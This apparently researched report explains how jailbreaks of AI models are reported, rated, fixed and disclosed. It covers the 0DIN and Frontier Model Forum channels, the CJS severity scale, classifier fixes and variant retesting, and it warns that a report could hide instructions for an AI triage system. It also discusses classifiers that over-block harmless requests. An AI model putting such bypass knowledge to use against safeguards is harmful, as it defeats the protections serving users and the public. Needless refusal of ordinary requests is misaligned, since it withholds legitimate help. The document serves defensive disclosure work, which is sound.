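A finder who doesn't want to contact every developer alone has several routes, and they differ most in who gets the details.

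CERT/CC takes reports from anyone and contacts the vendors itself. It may decline a valid report because the flaw is not severe enough or because it lacks the staff. It described the two jailbreaks in VU#667211 as low in severity on their own, so a finder with a similar jailbreak may need another way to reach the developers.

0DIN is a broker that pays for flaws and then deals with the companies affected. The finder can start with a summary that leaves out the method, and 0DIN says within three business days whether the flaw is in scope and roughly what it would pay. After receiving the full report, it tries to validate the flaw within two weeks. 0DIN's *Program Scope* lists $500 to $1,000 for a jailbreak that gets past a model's safeguards and $15,000 for extracting a model's weights. Finders must provide government-issued identification to be paid.

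Once 0DIN has a contract with the finder, it sends the affected developer an overview, and the developer can opt in to receive the full report. A developer that ignores the message never gets the prompt. 0DIN also markets a scanner and a feed of information about AI vulnerabilities. These can help deployers defend themselves, but a finder should ask who will see the details while the flaw is still unfixed.

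The AI Incident Database gathers cases from news reports so that people can study patterns of harm. Longpre and colleagues found no process for passing reports to affected companies at that database, at AVID, or at AIAAIC, a repository of AI incidents and controversies. Posting an unfixed jailbreak in a public database would alert attackers without reliably alerting the developers. *Linux Foundation представила SAFE* (Antipov, 2026) describes a newer Linux Foundation platform for exchanging reports of AI incidents and near misses.

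Developers also have their own private channel. In March 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, agreed to share information about flaws, threats and dangerous capabilities. The members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists jailbreaks among the flaws covered. Recipients may use what they learn only for safety and security, such as improving safeguards, testing models or planning for incidents.

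Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reports that members have used the agreement to exchange collections of jailbreaks and that the information helped them improve their safeguards. Longpre and colleagues found little sign of such sharing, but they studied what developers do with reports from outsiders, and a confidential exchange would leave little public evidence.

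The forum has not published how many jailbreaks its members shared or how many they fixed as a result. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want it to disclose how much members use the channel. Outsiders can't submit reports to the forum. DeepSeek, Mistral and the developer of Grok, all named in VU#667211, are not members, so even perfect sharing inside the forum would not have reached them. The forum plans to try sharing with other frontier developers.

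Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearinghouse to fill these gaps. It would accept jailbreaks all year from verified users and researchers. Its staff would grade each jailbreak on a scale that all the developers had helped write, and outside specialists would judge whether dangerous answers were correct. The clearinghouse would then notify every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time, under a time-limited embargo. It could also host shared examples for training safety classifiers.

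After the embargo, the finder would receive credit and a bounty paid from developers' contributions, and could publish the work. The clearinghouse would publish totals for each model, including the number of jailbreaks reported, their severity and how long the fixes took. None of the existing routes provides those figures, which would have answered most of the questions that VU#667211 left open. The proposed clearinghouse would be separate from the AI cybersecurity clearinghouse that the US government has called for.

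| Route | Who can submit | Who gets the details | When the public hears |
|---|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC | Anyone, though it may decline | Vendors that CERT/CC contacts | Usually after 45 days |
| 0DIN | Eligible researchers | 0DIN, and vendors that opt in | Model flaws: once 0DIN judges that mainstream models are no longer materially affected |
| Incident databases | Usually anyone | Readers of the database | When the database publishes the entry |
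| Frontier Model Forum | Members | Other members | No set date |
| Proposed clearinghouse | People with verified identities | All affected developers and relevant government bodies | After a limited embargo |

Identity checks are the weakest part of the clearinghouse plan. They make sense for someone submitting a jailbreak that elicits weapons instructions, but a tester who broke a usage policy to find a less dangerous flaw may prefer to stay anonymous, particularly if no safe harbor covers the work. The clearinghouse could accept anonymous reports of less dangerous flaws and require those testers to identify themselves only to get paid or to see other people's findings.

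### Setting one embargo for three companies

The researcher with the prescription jailbreak should send it to all three developers on the same day. If she tells them one at a time, the last one she tells will have the least time to fix the flaw before publication, as happened to X. She should also tell each developer that the others have the report, and ask them not to publish the method when they announce a fix. A detailed account of the first fix could give attackers everything they need to use the jailbreak on the other two models.

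The following schedule might work if the first developer can update its safety classifier quickly, the second has to retrain its model, and the third has released its weights.

| Day | Step (hypothetical) |
|---|---|
| 0 | The researcher sends the full report to all three developers and proposes day 45 for a public notice |
| 7 | The first developer blocks the jailbreak and privately shares its approach with the others |
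| 15 | The third developer has not replied, so the researcher asks CERT/CC to try |
| 30 | The third developer releases a safer version and warns the hosts it knows about |
| 45 | The researcher publishes a general notice without the prompt; the second developer has a partial fix and a date for the rest |
| 90 | The researcher decides whether publishing more detail would do more good than harm |

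This schedule discloses the flaw separately from the method of exploiting it. On day 45, the public learns which models were vulnerable, how often they failed and which developers have responded. The prompt stays private while the second developer finishes its work. If attackers begin using the jailbreak on day 10, the researcher should publish the notice earlier so that deployers can add their own filters.

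The published policies allow this approach but differ on when a flaw can be made public. CERT/CC's 45-day rule puts pressure on every vendor, including the slowest, though CERT/CC will negotiate other dates. 0DIN waits to publish a model flaw until it decides that the flaw no longer materially affects mainstream models. That protects customers of the slowest developer, but without a deadline one developer could delay publication indefinitely. The finder must also stay silent until publication.

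Transluce, a nonprofit that investigates AI systems, has the policy best suited to transferable flaws. Its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2026) allows it to give the details of a vulnerability to other developers whose models could have the same flaw, and to companies that host those models. Transluce generally publishes security vulnerabilities in public systems within 60 days of notifying the developer, but it may agree to wait longer if the developer is making a good-faith effort to fix the problem.

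Transluce counts universal jailbreaks and the most serious failures involving cyberattacks or biology as security vulnerabilities. It decides case by case whether to warn developers about most other behavior, such as flattery or manipulation. Publishing immediately may be better for such behavior, since customers can choose a safer product and attackers gain little.

Open weights make any fixed date less useful, because the third developer cannot recall copies of the old version. Hosts and deployers can add filters if they hear about the flaw, but the developer may not know who they all are. Someone who wants to misuse the model can run it without a filter.

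Transluce may therefore withhold dangerous details permanently, especially for open-weight models and other systems that nobody can feasibly patch. A general warning to deployers about the prescription jailbreak would probably do more good than harm. The prompt for a jailbreak that produces accurate weapons instructions should stay private even after every developer has released a fix, because it will still work on the old weights.

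Transluce sometimes withholds a few of its attack prompts so that it can also check the repair. If a developer blocks only the examples it received, the withheld prompts will still work. The researcher could also withhold several wordings of her jailbreak, provided the developers have enough examples to reproduce the flaw.

### Whether 30 days is long enough

The usual embargo for software is getting shorter. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (November 16, 2026) cuts the time the company gives other organizations to fix flaws it reports. From January 1, 2027, Anthropic will disclose high- and critical-severity vulnerabilities after 30 days and all others after 45, down from 90. It will aim to involve an outside coordinator after 15 days without a reply, instead of 30. Once a patch is available, it will wait 30 days before publishing the full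 technical details, down from 45.

Anthropic's first reason is that AI models can help write fixes, so repairs should take less time. Its second is that models are increasingly likely to find the same bug independently, so a bug is less likely to stay secret for 90 days. The existing seven-day limit for flaws under active attack stays the same. Anthropic will agree on a separate schedule for software that is hard to update and for flaws that require changing a technical standard.

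CERT/CC adopted the 45-day figure in October 2000 (CERT/CC, 2000), long before AI could find software vulnerabilities. Anthropic's previous policy gave vendors twice as long.

The argument about rediscovery applies strongly to jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that one of them found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four frontier models by combining simple, public techniques. Other people could find the same ones, so a developer should not assume that a jailbreak is harmless because only one tester has reported it.

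The argument about faster repairs is less convincing. A developer can sometimes block a whole class of jailbreaks quickly, and it can update its own servers without waiting for customers to install anything. But CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, found in earlier work that patches for machine-learning flaws often fix them only partly and can be expensive or make the system perform worse. A developer given 30 days to fix a flaw might install a crude filter that also blocks harmless questions. Retraining seems closer to the slow repairs for which Anthropic makes exceptions.

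Publishing a working prompt also does little to protect customers of a hosted model, who usually have no patch to install. They need to know that the safeguards failed and whether the developer has responded, and a general notice can cover both.

A limit of 30 or 45 days is therefore reasonable for a general notice about most jailbreaks, but not for releasing the prompts. Anthropic's new deadlines apply to flaws it finds in other organizations' software, not to jailbreaks that outsiders find in Claude, and its weapons-related bounty has no disclosure date. Anthropic could set a date for announcing that a safeguard had failed while keeping dangerous prompts secret.

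A deadline also has to be enforceable. Anthropic has not published some high- and critical-severity reports that passed its 90-day limit, and it is giving those maintainers another 30 days. Zorz (2026), in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*, points out that these flaws have already passed a deadline three times as long as the new one. Each delay may have been sensible, but vendors will notice if Anthropic keeps extending the deadline.

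### Objections to a shared system

A central store of unfixed jailbreaks would be a target for attackers. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge this risk and designed FLARE-AI to keep no reports by default. Each recipient still holds a copy, however, so a report sent to twelve organizations could leak from any of them. Their design would therefore send the full technical details to developers and only the public information to incident databases.

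The clearinghouse would be harder to protect, because it would need working prompts for grading and might hold large collections for training classifiers. It could reduce the risk by keeping weapons-related prompts on separate systems, deleting them after grading and sending each developer only the examples that work on its models. Members of the Frontier Model Forum already exchange collections of jailbreaks, so the risk is not a decisive argument against sharing, and the choice is partly about who holds such collections and under what rules.

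Developers may also worry that if they share the flaws they find, their spending on testing could benefit rivals that spend little. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) suggests how uneven the exchange might be. In July 2026, FAR.AI tested the safeguards of four frontier models under identical conditions to estimate the cost of getting reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The safeguards of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the testing, but getting past those of either Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300.

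The public has a strong interest in the report reaching the weaker developer, because many of the people at risk from a weak model have never used it. Anthropic and OpenAI might reasonably feel that they would give more than they received, but developers can share a jailbreak without explaining how their own classifiers work. The Frontier Model Forum adds legal and technical protections for intellectual property and antitrust compliance.

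This objection is much weaker when an outsider finds the flaw. The researcher with the prescription jailbreak isn't giving away any company's work when she tells all three developers, and a coordinator that receives reports directly from outsiders doesn't have to persuade competitors to help one another. Such a coordinator can still favor large companies, as Longpre and colleagues admit, because smaller developers may lack the staff to connect their systems to machine-readable reports. FLARE-AI uses ordinary email for some recipients, which should help smaller developers.

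The most serious objection is that no coordinator can make a developer fix anything. CERT/CC can set a publication date, which works well for software because vendors don't want customers to read about an unpatched flaw. The threat of publication is weaker for a dangerous jailbreak because the coordinator can't responsibly publish the prompt. Direct access to developers doesn't solve this either. Gleave's organization tests models for several of them, and he and Barton-Cooper write that the companies listen but dispute the severity of flaws, set their own timetables and don't guarantee that they will act.

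The clearinghouse would rely on public embarrassment instead. A table showing that one developer takes five days to fix serious jailbreaks and another takes ninety would give customers and legislators information they could act on, without helping attackers. But the developers would pay for the bounties and help write the grading scale, so a company that disliked its results could threaten to leave. That threat would be less effective if the clearinghouse had several sources of funding and committed to publishing results even for companies that refuse to take part.

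## How developers sort, rate and fix reported jailbreaks

When the model developer receives the pharmacy's report about forged prescriptions, it has to decide whether the flaw is real, how serious it is and what to do about it. The receiving team should acknowledge the report, reproduce the failure, group duplicates, find who is responsible for fixing the flaw, rate it, mitigate it, retest the model and tell the reporter what happened. Sometimes the order has to change. For example, if a jailbreak that produces weapons instructions is spreading on social media, the team should temporarily block it before rating it.

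### From the inbox to the right owner

An acknowledgment should give the reporter a case number, a way to send more details and a date for the next message. An automatic reply doesn't show that anyone has read the report. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that xAI sent Barton-Cooper only an automatic reply, even though his report included redacted evidence of step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon.

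Before adding a report to the queue, the developer should check whether the jailbreak is already public, whether anyone has been harmed and whether the report contains illegal material. If any of these is true, the developer should act the same day.

The team then replays the reporter's exact messages on the same model version, through the same access route and with the same settings, enough times to compare its own failure rate with the pharmacy's 13 in 20. Even if the newest version refuses every time, the case may need to stay open because some deployers may still be using the version in the report. Someone qualified should also read the answers. A pharmacist can tell whether the forged prescription would fool anybody, which matters for the rating even though the model should have refused either way.

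Duplicate reports are harder to recognize for jailbreaks than for software bugs, since two jailbreaks with different wording may exploit the same weakness. In practice, two reports are duplicates if one fix resolves both, which nobody can know until the fix exists. The team can group reports provisionally by model, technique and type of request, then rerun every prompt in the group after the fix and reopen the reports whose prompts still work. It should also count how many people report each jailbreak, because one that five people independently report in a week is easy to find, and criminals have probably found it too.

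The owner of a report is whoever can change the part that failed. For a weakness in the model, that may be the staff who train it or the staff who run the safety classifier, and one named person should be responsible so that neither group waits for the other. If the model on its own refuses 19 times in 20, the fault is probably in the pharmacy's product, and the team should tell the reporter that instead of closing the case as "not reproducible".

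### Anthropic's draft severity scale

The team has more cases than staff, so it has to choose which to fix first. Software security has a shared measure for this, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which scores each vulnerability from 0 to 10. Jailbreaks had no agreed equivalent when the US government suspended access to Claude Fable 5. Quartz reported that Anthropic afterward began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners.

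Anthropic published an early version in July 2026 as the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale. It has five levels: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below it. A jailbreak's level depends on four axes.

| Axis | Question | Lowest scores | Highest scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does the jailbreak take attackers beyond the tools they already have? | No further | Expert-level output, or a large speed-up for experts, with severe consequences |
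| Breadth | On how many targets, tasks or types of attack does it work? | A single vulnerability | Many different ones |
| Ease of weaponization | How much effort and skill does it take to turn the technique into an attack? | Skilled prompting and many retries | Success on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily can an attacker get the technique? | Months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter is keeping it secret | It is public, or almost as easy to find |

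Capability gain concerns skill at hacking and ease of weaponization concerns skill at using language models, so a jailbreak that takes weeks of clever prompting could still give an expert hacker something new. Unreliable output lowers the capability gain. If only a few of the model's exploits work and only an expert can pick them out, the attacker still needs the expertise that the model was supposed to replace.

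The team adds the four scores to get a provisional level. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0, however broad or well known it is. Otherwise, the team may raise the provisional level but not lower it. Anthropic suggests raising it when a single output is dangerous enough to need its own response, when no fix is likely soon, or when the jailbreak makes another open flaw materially worse.

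The floor prevents a manager from lowering a high rating because the fix is inconvenient. It is less effective at stopping a team from scoring the axes low initially, and a zero for capability gain ends the rating process immediately.

On the discoverability axis, a jailbreak scores lower if the researcher keeps it secret than if she posts it online. This fairly reflects the danger on the day of the report, but the score is out of date as soon as the technique leaks or a second person reports it. Secrecy should make little difference when a jailbreak combines simple public techniques, as many in Barton-Cooper and Gleave's account did, because Anthropic gives the full score to anything so easy to find that it is effectively public.

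### The same jailbreak at two dates

Anthropic illustrates the scale with a hypothetical in which a jailbroken model finds Log4Shell, a real vulnerability in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021.

The example is set in December 2021 and assumes that no other tool or model could have found the vulnerability, so the capability gain is large. If the technique finds only this one vulnerability, it scores zero for breadth, which lowers the provisional level. But Anthropic lists finding a new, hard-to-find critical vulnerability in widely deployed software as a reason to raise the final level, even if the technique is narrow or unreliable. The example closely matches that description, so a team could reasonably raise the level to critical.

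Today, the same jailbreak would rate CJS-0. Every vulnerability scanner now detects Log4Shell, so the attacker gains nothing from the jailbreak and the team doesn't assess the other axes. The model does the same thing in both cases, but the rating differs because the tools available to everyone else have changed.

This is a sensible measure of added danger, but it can lead the triage team to underrate a jailbreak. A careful researcher will often demonstrate a jailbreak on an old, well-known vulnerability to avoid creating a new weapon. A team that rated only her example would give it zero. The team should first check whether the technique also works on harder tasks, since an attacker would try them.

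### Problems with a moving baseline

Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) describes the general difficulty of choosing a baseline for judging a model. A fixed baseline is consistent but may put a company at a disadvantage if competitors use weaker safeguards. Comparing the model with whatever is currently available allows "risk creep", a gradual rise in danger in which no single step looks large. The Forum considers the choice an open question.

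The CJS scale uses the second method. If a careless developer releases a model that writes working exploits for anyone, a jailbreak that gets the same exploits from a well-guarded model scores lower. The developer of the well-guarded model then has less reason to fix the flaw, even though it did not cause the drop in score.

Jailbreaks that work on several models could make comparisons with existing tools circular. Suppose one prompt unlocks the same hacking help in two developers' models and nothing else provides it. Each developer could count the other's jailbroken model as an existing tool and rate its own flaw at zero. To prevent this, the baseline should exclude anything an attacker can get only by jailbreaking another model. The team should also record the date of each rating and the tools it used for comparison, so that someone can check later whether the danger fell or just became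 common.

### What the scale leaves out

The forged-prescription jailbreak has no CJS level because the scale covers only hacking. The team could borrow the scale's axes and ask what the model adds to an ordinary web search, how many kinds of document the technique can forge, how many attempts it takes and how many people know about it. These questions suit forgery because, like hacking, it involves an attacker who wants something from the model. The axes don't work for the vaguer warnings in Spanish, which put the customer at risk without any attacker. That flaw would be rated "informational" because it adds no capability, even if people were taking the wrong dose.

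The scale's ratings also do not account for where the model is running. The security newsletter Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* points out that the same technique poses a very different risk in a customer service chatbot than in an agent that can change a company's live systems. It expects that deployers will have to add that context themselves, and predicts from experience with CVSS that most will not do so.

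According to Resilient Cyber, research published by the ACM, a computing society, found that choosing which vulnerabilities to fix by CVSS severity alone was no better than choosing at random. CISA has since replaced its CVSS-based repair deadlines with a decision method that considers, among other things, whether attackers are already using the flaw and whether the affected system is exposed. AI developers can similarly rate a jailbreak's urgency separately from its severity. A medium-severity jailbreak that criminals are already using may need attention before a high-severity one that a single researcher has reported in confidence.

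### Who checks the grade

Under the draft, developers would rate the severity of jailbreaks in their own models. They have a reason to give low ratings, since companies like to advertise that their models withstood outside testing. Barton-Cooper and Gleave add that most developers keep their rating rules secret, and that the rules differ so much that one company may consider minor a flaw that another rates as most severe.

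A public, shared scale would fix part of this. A researcher could see why her finding got a low rating and say which axis she disputes, and a government could compare reports from two companies. Hacking is a good place to start because the outputs are relatively easy to check by running the exploit. A biology scale would be harder to apply because it would be unsafe to test dangerous instructions by following them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest building on existing standards such as BioTIER.

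Several groups are now writing rating scales. By July 2026, OWASP, a nonprofit known for its lists of common software risks, had reached version 0.8 of its scoring system for all kinds of AI vulnerabilities. 0DIN has a CVSS-like score for jailbreaks. In November the Frontier Model Forum proposed a CVSS-style system that grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, according to *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026). All four companies named as drafting the CJS scale are members of the Forum, which makes it more likely that large developers will settle on one system.

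The system is still not independent. The newsletter Resilient Cyber argues that a scale owned by the companies it rates will lack credibility, and would prefer that a body such as OWASP take over the work. Its author is a founding member of OWASP's scoring project, so the recommendation is not neutral, but the conflict of interest he describes is real.

Who owns the scale probably matters less than whether there is a right to appeal. Even with an excellent scale, the developer's staff will make most of the judgments about what counts as an "expert-level" output. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose that an independent expert review disputed grades. The developer could overrule the expert only with its leadership's approval, and it would include such cases in published statistics, so people outside the company could see if it did this often. The expert would need to see the prompt and the full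 output, so appeals about weapons would have to go to a small group of vetted people.

### Quick and slow fixes

A developer can suspend the accounts that use a jailbreak, change its safety classifier or retrain the model. These fixes differ most in how much they cover and how many harmless requests they block.

| Fix | Speed | Coverage | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account suspension | Fast, once the developer identifies the account | Only the people behind that account, until they open another | All of them, for everyone who uses the account |
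| Stricter classifier setting | Fast | Many techniques on the same subject | Most |
| Classifier trained on the reported technique | Slower, as it needs examples and tests | The technique and, with luck, its relatives | Usually fewer |
| Retraining the model | Slowest | Every product that adopts the new version, even where no classifier runs | Varies; other behavior may change too |

Suspending an account is a suitable response to a criminal who uses one account. It is a poor response when the account belongs to a deployer, such as a pharmacy, because it would cut off thousands of customers to stop one. It is also the wrong response to someone who has just reported a flaw in good faith.

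The stricter setting widens what Anthropic calls the safety margin, the band of probably harmless requests that a classifier blocks to make sure it catches the harmful ones. Anthropic set a wider margin for Fable 5 than for earlier models, which can disrupt legitimate research. When Resilient Cyber's writer asked Fable 5 for recent literature on jailbreaks for his article on jailbreak scoring, the classifier moved him to an older model.

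When an attack is rare, even an accurate classifier can block many more honest users than attackers. Suppose 100,000 people a day ask products built on the model about prescriptions, and 50 of them want to forge one. A new classifier stops 48 of the 50 and wrongly blocks 0.5% of everyone else, which is about 500 honest people a day, or ten for each forger. The developer should probably look for a narrower fix in this case, but the same ratio would be well worth accepting to block instructions that could kill thousands of people.

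Training a classifier on a reported jailbreak can block it very effectively. After Amazon researchers reported the Fable 5 jailbreak, Anthropic trained a classifier that blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases, a figure that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation verified, according to Resilient Cyber. The figure covers only that technique and doesn't measure how many related ones would still work.

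Retraining teaches the model itself to refuse, but the developer has to test everything else the new version does, and deployers who stay on the old version remain exposed. A team can often combine the fixes by using a strict classifier setting for the first few days, replacing it with a trained classifier, and improving the training data for the next model. The strict setting needs an end date, or it tends to stay in place, because the people it wrongly blocks seldom complain to anyone who can change it.

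Developers can monitor users as well as block requests. After a fix, monitoring can show whether people who used the old jailbreak have moved on to a new one. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025) covers classifiers and user monitoring, and notes that deployers may be able to use both. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* also pairs blocking safeguards with monitoring.

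In June 2026 Apostol Vassilev of the US standards agency NIST published a proof that no finite set of guardrails can stop every adversarial prompt. Even the newest models sometimes fail. According to Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, a single jailbreak attempt has a 1.4% chance of getting help with chemical weapons from GPT-6.2 Astra and a 5.7% chance from Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have about even odds against GPT-6.2 Astra after 50 tries. They are probably not independent, since a model that resists one method may also resist similar ones. A jailbreak should count as fixed when the failure rate has dropped below a stated limit on a stated set of tests, because requiring a rate of zero isn't sensible.

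### Retesting with variants

Resending the reporter's prompt is the easiest way to test a fix, but it shows very little by itself, because a classifier can learn to recognize one wording while the underlying weakness remains. The team therefore needs to test with prompts that the people who built the fix have never seen.

Someone outside the team fixing the jailbreak should write the prompts that test the fix. Some should reword the original prompt or translate it. Others should apply the same technique to a different forbidden request, spread it over several messages or send it through another product. The reporter may have held back a few wordings for this purpose and can run them herself.

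The team also needs harmless requests that resemble the harmful ones, such as a question about how pharmacists detect forgeries, because a model that refuses everything would pass any test made up only of attacks. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced a safety index in December that measures whether models refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones. The index also includes a test of whether refusals hold up under common adversarial techniques.

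The results for the prescription jailbreak might look like this.

| Test (hypothetical) | Before the fix | After the fix | 95% Wilson interval after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported wording: model complies | 65 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 0% to 4% |
| Unseen variants: model complies | 61 of 100 | 38 of 100 | 29% to 48% |
| Harmless questions: model refuses | 3 of 100 | 15 of 100 | 9% to 23% |

The fix removed only a little more than a third of the problem when tested on variants of the reported prompt, though it worked very well on the original wording. It also blocks more of customers' harmless questions. The team should therefore keep working on the classifier before closing the case. The interval for the variants assumes a hundred different prompts. Running twenty prompts five times each would provide less information, because repeated runs of the same prompt tend to give similar results.

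The choice of variants can also hide weaknesses. MLCommons (2026), an industry group that develops AI benchmarks, warns that organizations test against different, unstated sets of attacks, which makes their results hard to reproduce and their claims of coverage hard to defend. A team can avoid this by listing the families of techniques it will test before it sees any results, and by reporting a failure rate for each, since an average of 5% could hide one family that works half the time.

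If the fix is a classifier, the team should repeat the test on an internal copy with the classifier switched off, which outsiders can't do. If the model still complies, the classifier is its only protection, and any product that uses the model without the classifier has none.

The developer should then add the prompts to a permanent set that it runs on every new version, because old jailbreaks can still work on newer models. *Security Stress Test* (FAR.AI, 2026) found that a public jailbreak for an earlier DeepSeek model worked unchanged on DeepSeek-V4-Pro. 0DIN turns findings from its bounty program into tests of this kind for two open-source testing tools, Nvidia's garak and Microsoft's PyRIT. A developer should also keep some prompts private, since a model trained on the public ones may pass without being safer.

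### Telling the reporter

In its final message to the reporter, the team should state whether it reproduced the flaw, what severity level it assigned and why, what it changed, and how well the change worked against variants of the jailbreak. The reporter can't tell from "We have addressed this issue" whether the team repaired the classifier or only closed the ticket. If the repair is partial, the team should say so and give a date for the next update. It needn't explain how the classifier works.

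A rejection needs a specific reason because the reporter's next step depends on it. If the team could not reproduce the failure, she can send more trials. If it already had a report of the failure, she can ask for the status of the earlier case. If it found the model's answer harmless, she can appeal the rating, and if it traced the fault to another company, she can contact that company.

### British advice on running a program

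In September 2025, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and AI Security Institute published advice on programs that invite the public to report ways around AI safeguards. The AI Security Institute's *From bugs to bypasses* examines how far methods from software security can help. The two agencies broadly welcome these programs and expect them to keep safeguards effective after release, encourage responsible disclosure and give researchers practice.

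Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* summarizes the main recommendations for safeguard bypass disclosure programs. A developer should define the scope clearly enough for participants to know what counts as success. Before opening the program, it should review its own safeguards and deal with the weaknesses it finds. It should also make reports easy to track and reproduce, for example with unique IDs and tools for copying and sharing a conversation.

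The second recommendation saves the most work. A company that opens a bounty with a known weakness will pay outsiders to report it repeatedly, and its staff will have to sort the duplicates. The third shifts work from the reporter to the software. If a button attached the model version, settings and full conversation to each report, an ordinary user could send a better report than many experts do now.

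The agencies also caution that triage can take a lot of staff time, that a developer needs sound basic security first, and that having a program does not alone make a model safer. They leave several questions open, including how to rate a bypass without knowing where the model is used, what incentives to offer, and how to handle attacks that transfer between models. The CJS scale only partly resolves the question of rating, since it does not take deployment into account.

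### Too many reports

AI has made reports much easier to write but hardly any easier to judge. A chatbot can produce a polished account of a flaw that doesn't exist, with invented output, and one person can send the same jailbreak fifty times with small changes. Honest reporters also create extra work when many of them use similar models and find similar flaws.

Jailbreaks are easier to replay automatically than most software flaws. A script can send the reported messages to the right version of the model 20 times and attach the results before anyone opens the report. The script should not close cases by itself, because AI judges disagree about what counts as a harmful answer, as Larsen found, and a malicious reporter could hide instructions in a report for the AI system that reads it.

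Stricter filters save more time but lose some real flaws. Suppose a team gets 1,000 reports a month, of which 50 are genuine, and spends half an hour on each report, or 500 hours in all. A filter that rejects 90% of the bad reports and 10% of the genuine ones leaves 140 reports and 70 hours of work, but it also discards five real flaws. Spot checks won't reliably find them, because a random sample of 50 from the 860 rejected reports would contain none of the five about three times in four. The team has to rely on reporters to object, so a rejected reporter needs an easy way to reach a person.

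Filters are most likely to reject genuine reporters who differ from the usual ones. A rule that favors people with a record of accepted reports shuts out newcomers. A rule against text that seems AI-written penalizes people who use a chatbot because their English is weak. A rule that requires a complete technical report excludes the pharmacy's customer, who can't know the model's version.

Filtering reports by evidence is fairer, as in Anthropic's public bounty, which asks for a working demonstration. For jailbreaks, a reasonable minimum would be the exact messages and the number of attempts. A developer can require both for paid reports, since money attracts most of the mass-produced ones, and keep an unpaid channel open for people who have only a worrying answer and the time they saw it.

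## What deployers and developers must tell each other

When the pharmacy's AI assistant has a flaw, the pharmacy will often hear about it before the developer does. Suppose a customer tells the support desk that the assistant explained how to forge a prescription. The support agent can only file messages under deliveries, refunds or website errors, so the agent chooses website errors. The web team finds the conversation, adds a line to the assistant's standing instructions and checks that the assistant now refuses. The agent thanks the customer and closes the ticket.

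The pharmacy's staff have done their jobs, but the developer still doesn't know about the problem. Someone would have to test whether the model also fails on its own, and then decide whether to tell the developer. A large bank would probably give that decision to its security team. At a pharmacy chain, it could belong to the web team, the privacy officer or the lawyers, and each could reasonably assume that it belongs to someone else.

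### Where the complaint can go next

| Exit | Who receives it | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Support ticket to the developer | Staff who mostly deal with bills and outages | They treat it as a question about how to use the model |
| Account manager | A salesperson who knows the pharmacy | Small customers may not have one |
| Cloud host | The host's support or security staff | The host adds a filter or does nothing, and the developer never hears |
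| Public bounty or jailbreak mailbox | The developer's security or safety staff | The bounty excludes jailbreaks, or nobody replies |
| Local filter and silence | Nobody | Every other product on the model stays exposed |

A developer's mailbox for flaw reports, where one exists, is the best first choice because the people who read it can assess a jailbreak. But a deployer may not know about it. Longpre and colleagues found that even many AI researchers were unaware of OpenAI's and Anthropic's reporting routes, and that developers often have two or three addresses for different kinds of report. A deployer with an account manager should copy them in, because the account manager can't assess the flaw but has a commercial reason to find someone who can.

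A company that hosts a model can be very effective at reporting flaws to its developer. Amazon, whose cloud service offers Claude, found the method of getting past Claude Fable 5's safeguards that led to the model's suspension in June 2026. According to ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"*, Amazon reportedly took its findings to Anthropic first, and its chief executive, Andy Jassy, also discussed the matter with US officials. But Amazon was reporting its own researchers' work, so the case doesn't show that a host would forward a complaint from a customer, such as a pharmacy, as energetically.

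### What developers invite and promise

Contracts for online services commonly require customers to report stolen passwords and unauthorized use of their accounts. If someone jailbreaks a pharmacy's chat assistant, neither description fits well, since the pharmacy invited the public to use the assistant. Unless its contract covers model flaws, the pharmacy probably has no clear contractual duty to report one to the developer.

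The public programs invite reports but don't require them, and they mostly address researchers. For example, Microsoft's advice on reporting flaws in OpenAI's models is addressed to researchers, so a deployer that rents one of these models through Microsoft has to work out whether the advice also applies to deployers.

Developers promise deployers less in return. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic says that when it identifies a significant jailbreak or pattern of misuse, it will investigate quickly, notify "appropriate government counterparts" and give them its new safeguards to test. It is also setting up a round-the-clock team to watch its main channels for jailbreak reports. The commitments do not mention notifying deployers.

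Yet that jailbreak directly affected deployers. On June 12, the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using the model. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone at once. When it restored the model on July 1, customers of its own platform had a date for regaining access, while those who used Fable 5 through Amazon, Google or Microsoft had only a promise of access "as quickly as possible".

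The repair also changed how the model behaved. Anthropic's new safety classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, and Anthropic sends blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. A company that sells a coding assistant built on Fable 5 could get complaints that its product had become worse. Anthropic announced the change publicly, which developers don't always do, but deployers still had to read the announcement and recognize that it affected their products.

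A developer has a fair reason not to send the details of an unfixed jailbreak to thousands of customers, because one of them would leak the details. The developer could still tell customers which versions are affected, what kind of request gets through, when to expect a fix and what else the fix may change. The pharmacy would then know enough to switch off a feature for a week.

### The duty to report in the European Union

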